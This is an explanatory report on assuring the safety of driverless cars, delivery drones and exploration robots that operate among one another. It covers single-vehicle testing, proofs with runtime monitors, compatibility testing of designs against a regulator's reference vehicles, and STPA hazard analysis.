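# Assuring the safety of driverless cars, drones and exploration robots that act among one another

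## The vehicles, their surroundings and how one is tested alone

An autonomous vehicle is a car, drone or robot that chooses its own movements without a driver or pilot. A person sets the goal (an address, a parcel to drop, a rock to examine), and the vehicle's software works out the route, the speed and when to stop. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that such a vehicle is acceptably safe in the conditions for which its maker offers it. Engineers have mostly done this for one vehicle at a time. In use, the vehicle moves among people and machines that respond to it, and some of those machines are also autonomous, so evidence about one vehicle alone may not apply.

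The surroundings also distinguish autonomy from ordinary automation, according to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper from a working group of the engineering body IEEE. A robot in an assembly plant may run all day without help, but the plant, unlike a city street, strictly controls everything the robot will meet, so its engineers can predict each of its decisions.

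### Three kinds of vehicle in late 2026

The best-known driverless cars belong to Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars and offered rides in 15 US cities, according to Ramirez's Reuters article *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, which attributes the fleet size to unnamed sources. That size is plausible, since Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In California alone, the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Ramirez and InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* both report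 that Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

Other makers' cars share the same territory. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) reports that the public register in Texas listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 from Waymo on November 11. Registration only permits a car to run without a driver, and some registered cars may be sitting in a depot, so the count shows whose cars may meet in Texas but not how often they do.

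Zipline, a drone company, runs what it calls the world's largest delivery network, which began with medical supplies for hospitals and now also carries restaurant meals. In July, Zipline (2026) announced that it had passed 2.5 million commercial deliveries, with every flight fully autonomous and roughly 70% of flights in the United States. A month later, Zipline (2026) put the distance flown at more than 135 million miles and announced a plan with Uber for a million deliveries a day, about as many as it had made in the whole previous year. The STAT Trade Times' *Zipline raises $1.5bn to expand US drone delivery network* (2026) reports the funding for some of that growth. Zipline gives its scale in deliveries and miles but does not give the number of aircraft. It also compares its safe miles with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance, but this compares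 flying with driving and does not show how often two drones came near each other.

Exploration robots are far fewer. NASA has two rovers working on Mars, Perseverance and Curiosity. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that Perseverance reached 45.22 kilometres on October 11, 2026, the longest drive on any world other than Earth. The two rovers work in different craters and will not meet, but NASA also plans to send three small rovers to the Moon and leave them to divide an area among themselves, according to *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026).

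### Sensing, planning, acting

All three kinds of vehicle run the same basic loop. *Nasa's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* (Geo News, 2026) includes a Reuters interview in which Steven Lee, who manages NASA's two Mars rovers, describes Perseverance's version. The rover takes stereo images of the terrain ahead (sensing), builds a three-dimensional map from them and selects the safest path towards its goal (planning), and then drives (acting). It then repeats the cycle with new images. Lee says that 90% of Perseverance's drives run this way, without human intervention.

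A car's loop has an extra step in the middle, in which the planning software forecasts where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds before choosing a path. A rover doesn't need to do this for a boulder, which will still be where the image showed it when the rover arrives. The car's forecast can also be wrong in a way that a map of boulders can't, because a cyclist, for example, is watching the car and predicting its movements too.

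How long a vehicle takes to compute also matters. Earlier Mars rovers had to stop and compute before each stretch of driving, but Perseverance's fast second processor has largely removed those pauses. A car on a freeway cannot stop to compute. Suppose it is travelling at 25 metres per second and takes a fifth of a second to go from sensing to acting. It will cover five metres before anything it has just sensed can affect its steering or brakes.

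Errors can enter at any stage of the loop, which makes even simple requirements awkward to check. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that a vehicle which sees a pedestrian must stop at least ten feet away. To show that a vehicle obeys this rule, an engineer has to reason about how the sensors register a pedestrian, what the software decides when it recognises one, and how the brakes carry out that decision. Leahy and colleagues think that verification may be feasible at any one of these levels. The hard part is connecting the levels, which any claim about the whole vehicle requires.

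### Words for the surroundings

The *operating domain*, which engineers call the operational design domain, is the set of places, speeds, weather and traffic for which a vehicle is approved. A learner's licence that rules out driving at night sets a similar domain for a person. Authorities can also shrink a domain. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in every market that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). According to CBS News, the department said Waymo had already taken corrective action over similar incidents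 in May.

In a *heterogeneous environment*, road users or machines of different kinds, makers and rules of behaviour share the same space. One example is a supermarket car park, with its trolleys, toddlers, reversing vans and occasional cyclist. Driverless cars also differ from one another. Waymo carries passengers in Los Angeles and Amazon's Zoox tests its cars there, and both makers use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Tesla, whose cars may follow, does not use it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*. Two cars with different sensors and software can represent the same junction differently.

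An *interaction* is a situation in which one vehicle's behaviour changes another's, which in turn affects the first. For example, a driver on a slip road edges towards the main carriageway, the driver alongside slows down, and the first driver moves into the gap. If the second driver had sped up, the first would have braked, so neither driver's behaviour can be understood on its own.

Interactions are a kind of *feedback loop*, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and either damps or amplifies the original disturbance. Two tables of diners who keep raising their voices to be heard over each other are in an amplifying loop. A thermostat that cuts the heating as a room warms up is part of a damping loop.

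### Testing one vehicle

A standard test of a single vehicle leaves out the loop between vehicles. In one example, a car cuts in on a freeway (the figures are invented). The engineer first fixes the *scenario*: a dry, straight road, the *vehicle under test* in the middle lane at 25 metres per second, and a slower car in the next lane at 20. The vehicle under test, called the "ego vehicle" in the engineering literature, is the one whose behaviour the engineer is assessing.

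The engineer can then script the surrounding traffic, so that the slower car changes lane when it is exactly 30 metres ahead, whatever else happens. The engineer can also replay a recording of real traffic, with each car following the positions and timing that the sensors logged. Both methods fix the other cars' movements before the run begins.

Then the engineer writes down a *pass criterion*, such as no contact and never less than five metres between the cars, and starts the run in a simulator or on a closed track. Suppose the vehicle under test needs one second to respond and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It closes on the other car by 5 metres during the delay and by about another 4 while slowing to the other car's speed. About 21 metres remain, so the vehicle passes. The engineer repeats the run with cut-ins at 25, 20, 15 and 10 metres. At 10 metres, the gap shrinks to less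 than one metre, so the vehicle fails even though the cars do not touch. Together, the results map the conditions in which the vehicle passes.

The map rests on the assumption, seldom stated in the test report, that the traffic does not change its behaviour because of the vehicle under test. The scripted car changes lane even if a human driver would have checked the mirror and waited. There is no car behind the vehicle under test that has to brake when it does, and in a replay the car behind would keep to its recorded course even if that took it through the vehicle under test.

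The assumption that the surroundings do not react to the vehicle is close to exact on Mars. Verma describes how Perseverance's team ran thousands of simulations before raising the rover's tilt limit to 24 degrees and cutting the required clearance under its belly to 20 centimetres. The boulders in Jezero Crater would not behave differently because a rover was approaching. The assumption is a fair approximation on a nearly empty road at night, but it is plainly false for a busy merge, where the evidence would be most useful.

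### What a proof covers

Leahy and colleagues argue that autonomous vehicles operate in too wide a variety of situations for exhaustive testing to be the main way to verify them. *Verification* means finding out whether a system meets a stated set of requirements. One alternative to testing is to build a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings and prove that a requirement holds in every run of the model.

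Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, worked through a small case of this kind. A delivery robot drives down a lane in a simulated building while an obstacle comes the other way. Static obstacles fill the lanes on either side, and the robot's sensors reach only a limited distance. At each step the obstacle takes an arbitrary speed up to some maximum. The robot's software must start to brake once the obstacle is closer than

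$$d_{\text{collision}} = v_r\,t_b + v_{\max}\,t_b + b,$$

where $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $t_b$ the time it needs to stop, $v_{\max}$ the highest speed that the designers assume for the obstacle, and $b$ a buffer that they set by experiment. The first term covers the robot's own travel while it brakes (generously, since a robot that slows evenly covers half of that), and the second covers the obstacle's travel in the same time.

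The requirement is *passive safety*, which the paper credits to Maček and colleagues and which means that no collision may occur while the vehicle itself is moving. A state is safe if the vehicle can brake to a stop from it without a collision. In the model, this means that the robot's speed must be zero whenever an obstacle occupies the next position ahead in its lane. Aniculaesei and colleagues checked this condition with UPPAAL, a program that works through all the runs the model allows. The condition holds as long as the assumed maximum speed is at least as high as the true one. If the assumed maximum is lower, the robot brakes too late.

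A made-up example shows how abruptly the guarantee ends when an obstacle moves faster than assumed. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and needs 2 seconds to stop. It starts to brake when an obstacle is 3.3 metres away, a distance that includes a 0.3-metre buffer and assumes obstacles move at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If a person approaches at 1.5 metres per second, they cover 3 metres in those 2 seconds, while the robot, slowing evenly, covers 1. Together they need 4 metres but have only 3.3, so they collide while the robot is still moving. The proof is correct, but it covers only obstacles that stay within the assumed speed limit.

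Aniculaesei and colleagues argue that a result engineers prove at design time may not hold at run time if the system's surroundings are dynamic and heterogeneous. Their remedy is a *monitor*, a separate program that compares an obstacle's observed speed with the assumed maximum while the robot drives. In their example, the designers assume a limit of 0.2. The true limit is 0.15 at first, so the assumption holds. When the true limit later rises to 0.25, the monitor detects the mismatch and the robot goes into a passively safe state.

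The proof is stronger than a scripted test in one respect, because UPPAAL considers every sequence of speeds below the limit, including those an obstacle would produce by reacting to the robot. So the proof need not assume that others ignore the robot, provided their reactions stay within the limit. But the right limit may depend on how people react to the robot. A nurse who would normally stroll may hurry to get past before the robot blocks the corridor. Designers can raise the limit to cover her, but the robot will then brake for people who are still far off.

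Passive safety is also a modest guarantee, because a vehicle that has stopped satisfies it whatever happens next. Of the 186 Waymo crashes that the Los Angeles Times counted in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, 82 occurred while the Waymo was stopped. All 82 are compatible with passive safety. In many of them the car may have been blameless, like the one that a truck hit from behind as it waited at a light, but the criterion does not distinguish that car from one that stopped abruptly where nobody expected it to. A stricter notion, *passive friendly safety*, also requires the vehicle to leave others enough room to avoid a collision themselves.

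Vehicles can also cause harm without contact. Waymo pointed out that its November encounters with the construction zones on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so they would have met a no-contact criterion. The state still judged that the cars posed an imminent hazard to the people working there. Leahy and colleagues put this sort of difficulty under *context*, because vehicles that act among people take on legal and social duties, which someone has to turn into requirements precise enough to check.

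Their other main heading is *uncertainty*, especially the kind that comes from not knowing what one has left out of the model. Bujorianu and Bujorianu address the same problem in *Interdisciplinary Modeling of Autonomous Systems Deployed in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*. A monitor helps only with assumptions that somebody thought to write down, and it cannot choose the remedy when one fails. Leahy and colleagues give the example of brakes that no longer slow a vehicle as fast as they should. A monitor can detect this, but engineers must also verify the choice of whether the vehicle should then brake earlier, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether.

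Leahy and colleagues name several ways a model can come to differ from the world. The vehicle may operate in a setting other than the one it was designed for, the setting may change over time, or the vehicle itself may change the setting. For example, if drivers learn that a driverless taxi always brakes for them, some will start to cut in front of it, and the traffic around it will then differ from the traffic its makers recorded before the launch.

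## Why vehicles that pass alone can fail together

The traffic around a driverless car also changes when another company starts a service in the same city. In October 2026 a video from Austin, Texas, showed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab facing one another on a narrow street lined with parked cars on both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab backed up, moved forward and backed up again without clearing the way, according to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). This Chinese news item relays the account of the person filming. Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026) calls it the first three-way standoff on film, after earlier ones between two robotaxis.

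The clip doesn't show what each car's software was computing, but all three could have passed their makers' tests. Edging forward often works with a human driver, who will reverse into a gap or wave the other car through.

Testing every combination of vehicles would catch such cases, but it is hardly practical. In California, 26 companies hold permits to test automated vehicles on public roads, which makes 325 pairs, not counting groups of three or different software versions. The companies keep their designs confidential, and a single software update can change two million cars overnight. In *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) therefore study a more practical scheme. A regulator publishes a few reference vehicles, called the *seed*, and each developer tests its own design against them without contacting other developers. The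 seed might consist of vehicles already on the road, or of vehicles that behave as the regulator wants future ones to behave. A United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping already works somewhat like this, since it specifies a set of cut-ins that every such system must handle.

The scheme is useful only if designs that pass against the seed are also safe with one another, and in general they are not. Li and colleagues begin with points on a plane, any two of which must lie within a fixed distance of each other. Suppose a group of walkers must all stay within ten metres of one another, but each checks only the distance to the guide. If one walker stands nine metres north of the guide and another nine metres south, both pass the check, but they are 18 metres apart.

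### When passing against the reference is enough

A *design* here means a kind of vehicle, with its hardware and software, and any number of copies may be in use. An *arrangement* is a list of designs in a particular order, with repeats allowed, such as the cars in one lane from front to back. Write $\Phi(a)$ for the set of outcomes that an arrangement $a$ can produce and $\mathcal{U}$ for the outcomes that the regulator considers unacceptable, such as a collision or a standoff that never ends. A set of designs $F$ is *compatible* if

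$$\Phi(a)\cap\mathcal{U}=\varnothing \quad\text{for every arrangement } a \text{ of designs from } F.$$

In a compatible set, every design must be safe with copies of itself and with the others, in any order and in groups of any size. For example, three designs that work well in pairs but block one another when all three meet are not a compatible set.

The seed, $F_0$, must itself be compatible. A design $\pi$ passes the basic test if the seed remains compatible when $\pi$ joins it. A *maximal compatible set* is a compatible set that contains the seed and would become incompatible if any other design were added. Li and colleagues interpret each such set as a *convention*, a shared way of settling who goes first or who moves aside. For example, cars built to drive on the left form one set and cars built to drive on the right form another, and the two sets cannot be combined.

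Let $\mathcal{M}(F_0)$ be the collection of all maximal compatible sets that contain the seed, and $S(F_0)$ the set of designs that pass. Li and colleagues prove that

$$S(F_0)=\bigcup_{F\in\mathcal{M}(F_0)}F,$$

so the passing designs are the members of all the maximal compatible sets pooled together. To see why, take any design that passes. With the seed it forms a compatible set, and one can keep adding designs to that set until no more will fit, which yields a maximal compatible set containing the original design. In the other direction, every member of a maximal compatible set passes, because removing designs from a compatible set cannot make it incompatible.

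It follows that the passing designs are all safe together if and only if there is exactly one maximal compatible set. Suppose there are two, $M_1$ and $M_2$. Some design in $M_2$ is missing from $M_1$, and adding it to $M_1$ would produce an incompatible set because $M_1$ is maximal. That design and every member of $M_1$ passed, so at least one arrangement of passing designs is unacceptable. If there is only one maximal compatible set, it contains all the passing designs, so every arrangement of them is acceptable.

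A developer therefore needs a stronger property than a pass. A design is *future-proof* if it can join any compatible set that contains the seed without making that set incompatible. The future-proof designs are the ones that belong to every maximal compatible set:

$$FP(F_0)=\bigcap_{F\in\mathcal{M}(F_0)}F.$$

Such a design is acceptable whichever convention the rest of the traffic settles on. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a paper on training software agents to work with unfamiliar partners, gives a related definition. It treats conventions as overlapping sets of behaviours and notes that an adaptive agent can belong to several of them. The requirement is severe for the walkers. With a single guide, only someone standing on the guide's own spot is future-proof, because anyone else is too far from some permitted position on the far side of the guide.

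### Three cars in one lane

Li and colleagues apply the theory to a line of cars in one lane, all travelling at the same speed $v_0$ with the same gap $g_0$ between bumpers. Two numbers describe a design: its emergency braking rate $b$, and the delay $\tau$ between the moment the car ahead starts to brake and the moment it brakes itself. When the front car makes an emergency stop, a follower needs a distance of

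$$h=v_0\tau+\frac{v_0^2}{2b}$$

to stop. It has $g_0+v_0^2/(2b_{\text{ahead}})$ available, which is the gap plus the distance that the car ahead covers while braking.

In this example with invented numbers, cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with gaps of 20 metres. The reference car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Cars A and B, from two different developers, both take 0.9 seconds to react, but A brakes at 6 and B at 8. The reference car therefore needs 43.3 metres to stop, A needs 51.3 and B needs 43.0. A car following the reference car or A has 53.3 metres in which to stop, but a car following B has only 45, because B brakes harder. The table shows how many metres remain between the two cars once both have stopped.

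| Following car | Behind the reference | Behind A | Behind B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | −6.3 |
| B | 10.3 | 10.3 | 2.0 |

A's developer can run A behind the reference, in front of it and behind another A, and no cars touch. B's developer gets the same result with B. But when A follows B, A is 6.3 metres short of the distance it needs and hits the stationary B at about 8.7 metres per second, or 31 km/h. Neither developer could have run that test, because neither had the other's car.

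Neither car has a defect that testing it alone would expose. B's strong brakes would count in its favour in most single-vehicle tests, and A's slow reaction does no harm behind a car that brakes as gently as the reference.

In this model, the hardest braking a maximal compatible set allows determines the longest stopping distance it allows. Every car may take up to 53.3 metres to stop if none brakes harder than 6, but only 45 metres if some brake at 8. Each value between 6 and 8 gives another maximal compatible set, so there are infinitely many. A can belong only to sets that limit braking to about 6.4 or less. If 8 is the hardest that any car can brake, B can belong only to the set that allows 8.

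### A stricter pass criterion or a larger reference set

For the braking model, Li and colleagues work out exactly which designs are future-proof. Let $b_{\text{ref}}$ be the hardest braking of any reference vehicle, $h_{\text{ref}}$ the longest stopping distance of any reference vehicle, and $b_{\lim}$ the hardest braking that any vehicle could achieve. A design is future-proof if

$$b\le b_{\text{ref}}\quad\text{and}\quad h\le\max\left(h_{\text{ref}},\;g_0+\frac{v_0^2}{2b_{\lim}}\right).$$

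A vehicle must brake no harder than the hardest-braking reference vehicle. It must also stop within the longest distance that any reference vehicle needs, unless it can stop safely behind the hardest braker possible. In the example, with $b_{\lim}$ at 8, this means braking at no more than 6 and stopping within 45 metres. A fails because it needs more than 45 metres to stop, and B fails because it brakes harder than 6.

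A developer can check both conditions by testing a new design with only the reference car and measuring how much of the gap remains. When one reference car follows another, 10 metres remain. When the reference car follows a new design, at least 10 metres must remain, but B leaves only 1.7. When a new design follows the reference car, at least 8.3 metres must remain, but A keeps only 2. The stricter criterion therefore rejects both cars and prevents the collision. But it excludes more than safety requires, because the regulator could safely have admitted either car without the other. B's better brakes also count against it under this criterion.

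The regulator can instead commit to one convention by enlarging the reference set. If it adds B, then A fails the basic test because it runs into B. Every design that passes can now stop within 45 metres. Only one maximal compatible set remains, so any design that passes the basic test is safe with every other design that passes.

Enlarging the reference set makes the basic test harder to pass, but it also increases the number of future-proof designs. Take a car C that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after 0.6 seconds. With the original reference alone, C is not future-proof, because A might be behind it and need 51.3 metres with only 48.6 available. Once B is added to the reference set, A can no longer pass the test, so C's developer need not allow for A, and C becomes future-proof. The general proof is similar. Every maximal compatible set that contains the larger reference set also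 contains the smaller one, so enlarging the reference set can only remove maximal sets from consideration. A design that belonged to all of them before still belongs to all that remain, so it stays future-proof.

The regulator could instead have added A. B would then fail, and cars that need up to 51.3 metres to stop would be future-proof as long as they braked no harder than 6. Both choices are safe, but they exclude different companies' cars, so choosing the reference vehicles is partly a commercial decision. Rules about following distance would also solve the problem, since A would stop in time if it kept about 26.4 metres behind B.

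### Yielding rules in a warehouse

Unlike the braking model, Li and colleagues' other case study has no formula for the future-proof designs, so they found the compatible sets by simulation. Robots move through a warehouse represented as a grid. They all plan their routes the same way and differ only in when they yield. Each design has a *yielding zone*, a subset of eight nearby cells, and the robot stops if another robot that is still working occupies a cell in that zone. Each of the eight cells can be in or out of the zone, which gives $2^8=256$ designs.

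A robot that yields waits for one to three time steps, chosen at random, and then moves to a free neighbouring cell, which helps to break deadlocks. Li and colleagues ran groups of four, five and six robots on three maps of corridors, with 360 sets of starting points and goals. They had already excluded sets that robots could complete while ignoring one another. A combination of designs was acceptable if no robots collided and all reached their goals within ten times the length of the longest route.

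Only 38 of the 256 designs were compatible with copies of themselves. These 38 form 96 maximal compatible sets, most with just two designs and none with more than five. The sets are small mainly because the designs yield to different sides. Of the 38, 18 yield to a robot diagonally ahead on the left, 16 yield to one on the right and 4 yield to both. A left-yielder and a right-yielder cannot avoid colliding in some encounters, so no compatible set contains both. Designs that yield to the same side can also be incompatible, and the largest compatible set of left-yielders has only 5 of the 18. The exact counts depend partly on chance, since the robots' random waits differ from run to run.

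Which designs are future-proof depends heavily on the choice of reference robots. Design 5 in Li and colleagues' numbering belongs to six maximal compatible sets that share no other design, so when it is the only reference, no other design is future-proof. Adding design 2 to the reference set leaves two maximal compatible sets, and only designs 2 and 5 are future-proof. Adding design 1 instead leaves a single set of five designs, all of which are future-proof.

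The warehouse also shows how the choice of measurements limits a test. Li and colleagues recorded only whether robots collided and whether they ran out of time. Every passing design has the same record of no collision and no timeout in every run with the reference robots. If several maximal compatible sets remain, only some of the passing designs are future-proof, but no test based on those records can distinguish them, so the only sound test would reject every design. In the braking model, the developer measures distances in metres, and three measurements are enough to calculate a car's braking rate and delay exactly. Anyone designing a reference test should therefore record how much distance or time was left, even when the requirement is only a yes or no.

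### What remains unsolved

Li and colleagues do not offer a method for choosing the reference vehicles. A seed that leaves only one maximal compatible set is the most convenient for testing, but one is hard to find when there are many possible designs and complicated outcomes, because there is usually no formula like the one for braking. Building practical tests is also an open problem. The best possible test admits every future-proof design that the measurements can distinguish from the rest, but identifying those designs is generally intractable. Practical tests will have to admit fewer designs, and nobody yet knows how to keep that loss small with a reasonable amount of computation.

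The set of possible designs also grows over time, so a design can stop being future-proof without changing. In the lane with one reference car, suppose a maker's car brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.55 seconds and stops in 44.3 metres. It is future-proof as long as nothing can brake harder than 8 m/s². A competitor then introduces a car that reacts quickly and brakes at 8.5 m/s². The new car passes the basic test because the reference car can barely stop in time behind it, but the older car cannot. Enlarging the seed counteracts this effect, so a regulator would have to keep revising the reference set after the first approvals.

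### From two simple models to real traffic

The general result holds for any vehicle designs, simple or complex, and any list of unacceptable outcomes, so a regulator cannot assume that cars that each pass a test against a common reference are safe together. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues illustrate the same kind of failure with more realistic driving software in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), where a simulated car avoids a scripted vehicle but collides when the other vehicle is autonomous too. The theory cannot determine how many maximal compatible sets there are in real traffic, or how often incompatible designs would meet.

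Cars in the braking model cannot make the two adjustments that drivers make most often, which are to widen the gap behind a vehicle that brakes hard and to brake at less than their full rate when that would spare the car behind. Real vehicles can do both, so the model probably exaggerates the problem for well-designed cars. Still, Zoox recalled its cars in 2025 after a federal investigation into abrupt braking that had led to accidents, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*.

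Many of the followers are also human. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counts 48 crashes, more than half of those it reviewed, in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In 24 of them, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or light, so its braking rate may have had little to do with the crash. The 13 rear-end crashes into a moving Waymo fit the braking model more closely. A reference set of only autonomous vehicles would omit the human drivers involved in most of these crashes.

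Evidence on incompatible conventions is mixed. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian practice. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Because the models were given opposing rules on purpose, the experiment measures the damage a mismatch does, not how often mismatches arise. Mismatches can also arise unplanned. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game with a single-file bridge in which the language models Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT 5.2 each arrived at a way of assigning roles that did not work with the other's.

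Software trained specifically to drive has done better. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes training simulated cars by having them practise with copies of themselves on the map of a new city. To test whether the cars had developed habits that work only with their own copies, the researchers trained five versions separately and tried every pairing. At the most successful stage in Singapore, 94.3% of drives succeeded whether a car met its own copies or another version. The paper credits this to a shared starting point, since every version first learned to imitate human drivers and was then penalised in training for drifting too far from that behaviour.

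If that explanation is right, human driving already works as an informal seed, and companies that learn from it may end up with fairly compatible cars. But the five versions came from one team, one method and one set of recordings, while Waymo, Zoox and Tesla share none of these. *Nocturne* (2022) also found no incompatible habits among separately trained driving agents, but those agents often failed in scenes that required interaction. The paper suggests that conflicts between conventions might appear only once the agents drive better.

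Results from a simulated mixed fleet fit that suggestion. *CoSafe* (2026) ran several driving systems on 46 routes where between two and eight autonomous vehicles had to cross, merge or change lanes near one another. A fleet that mixed three systems had 51 collisions. Fleets using only one of the three had 15, 21 and 142, an average of about 59, so mixing did not increase collisions overall. One system drove badly whichever systems it drove among. Collisions were so frequent even in single-system fleets that a modest additional effect of incompatibility would be hard to detect.

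The same experiments do show how separate precautions can conflict. When each car in a fleet running the driving system VAD had its own safety monitor, collisions fell from 133 to 26, but deadlocks rose from 1 to 16 because each car gave way without accounting for what the others were doing. *CoSafe* reports more deadlocks in all three fleets that used this monitor. A developer who tested only for collisions would have missed this increase.

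The theory assumes that the seed is a compatible set, but a regulator that wanted to include every vehicle already in service might not have one. If the Austin standoff counts as unacceptable and the cars' software could produce it again, no seed can contain all three designs as they were that day. Human drivers also collide with one another, so a seed that includes them can be compatible only if the regulator ignores outcomes below some probability threshold. Li and colleagues' definitions allow this, but neither of their case studies sets such a threshold.

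The theory also treats each design as fixed, but people change their behavior. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of traffic models, finds that few of them represent how drivers adapt as autonomous vehicles become more common, and that the long-term data needed to build such models do not exist at scale.

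## Finding the hazards that arise between vehicles

Li and colleagues' definition of compatible designs relies on a list of unacceptable outcomes, which somebody has to draw up before testing starts. A list of collisions alone would omit the deadlocks in the *CoSafe* simulations and the three-way standoff in Austin. Engineers call the search for such outcomes and their causes *hazard analysis*.

Older forms of hazard analysis examine a machine part by part. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the components, work out how each could fail and with what effects, and combine the results into a figure for the whole machine. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), this approach works if the components operate independently, behave the same way alone as together, have no feedback loops, and interact in ways that engineers can examine one pair at a time. Busy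 traffic meets none of these conditions because vehicles react to one another, often in groups of three or more.

In one of the handbook's examples, from the car ferries of Washington State, a local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Ferries move parked cars with their engines off, so the devices disabled all the rental cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the cars. Engineers still need failure analysis to learn what happens when a lidar unit fails, but it would not have found this hazard, because every device worked as designed.

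### The four steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson's alternative is *system-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when the people and software in charge of a process don't keep it within safe limits, even if no part has broken. The example below applies its four steps to an imaginary robotaxi company whose cars sometimes request help from remote staff.

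The company first lists the *losses* that its passengers and the city would not accept, such as an injury or a fire engine arriving too late. It then lists the *hazards*, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. One hazard is that a car comes too close to a person. Another is that stationary cars block a junction that others need, which an engineer who treats a single car as the whole system will probably overlook. An overloaded help desk is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on the list. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving the causes for later.

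Next, the company draws the *control structure*, which shows every controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. The car's software controls the brakes and steering. Remote staff can tell the software to proceed, managers decide how many staff are on shift and how many cars are in service, and a state regulator can restrict the managers. Each controller has a *process model*, an internal picture of whatever it controls, which may be wrong or out of date. Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw. For instance, if the car's software receives no feedback about how many other cars are waiting for help, it can't allow for a long wait when it chooses where to stop.

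In the third step, the company examines each command for circumstances in which it would create a hazard. Such an *unsafe control action* can take four forms.

| Form | Example in the imaginary fleet |
|---|---|
| A controller does not give a command | Remote staff do not answer a car that is standing in a junction |
| A controller gives a command | Staff tell a car to proceed while a police officer is holding back its lane |
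| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff release a car before the one that is blocking it |
| A command ends too soon or lasts too long | The software keeps the brakes on after the junction has cleared |

Each entry has to state its context, since no engineer would build in a command that was always unsafe.

The last step is to find the causes. A controller may break down, follow a faulty procedure, receive a bad command from a higher-level controller or have an incorrect model of the situation. The handbook also covers procedures that became inadequate as conditions changed. The company also looks for correct commands that are never carried out, perhaps because the message is lost or the car's software rejects it. Engineers can turn each of these *loss scenarios* into a design requirement or a test case.

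Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found everything those methods found and many more scenarios, at lower cost. They teach and promote the method, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. They also describe the four forms of unsafe control action as provably complete, but that guarantee doesn't cover the contexts in which an action is unsafe. An analyst still has to think of those, such as a power cut that darkens a third of a city. STPA is a worst-case analysis by design, so it doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is or how many cars it would strand.

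### When several controllers share a task

*Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) notes that interacting vehicles may come from different companies. Even within one company, checking each controller's commands separately can miss a hazard that arises only when two controllers' commands combine.

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) therefore extends STPA to look for unsafe combinations of control actions. Suppose two driverless cars reach a junction where the traffic lights have failed, and each can either enter or wait. If both enter, they may collide. Waiting is the cautious choice for each car, so an analysis of one car would approve it, but if both wait, neither gets through.

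The number of combinations grows quickly. If each of $n$ controllers can use or not use each of $m$ commands, there are $2^{mn}$ combinations. Two controllers with two commands each have 16 combinations, which Kopeikin and colleagues list in a table. Ten such controllers have more than a million. The researchers developed an algorithm to manage this growth and automate part of the search. They also list combinations by the order of events, such as one car starting to enter the junction before the other has finished leaving it.

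To find the causes of an unsafe combination, the analyst works through nine features of teamwork. These include whether the controllers coordinate, whether they understand the situation in the same way, how they hand over authority, and what happens when members or communication links come and go. Kopeikin's later thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, looks in particular for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. In a robotaxi fleet, a gap might be a junction that nobody is responsible for keeping clear. A transfer has gone wrong if the car's software has handed over a decision that the remote staff have not yet taken up. There is a mismatch if a police officer at the junction can see where a stalled car should go but has no way to move it.

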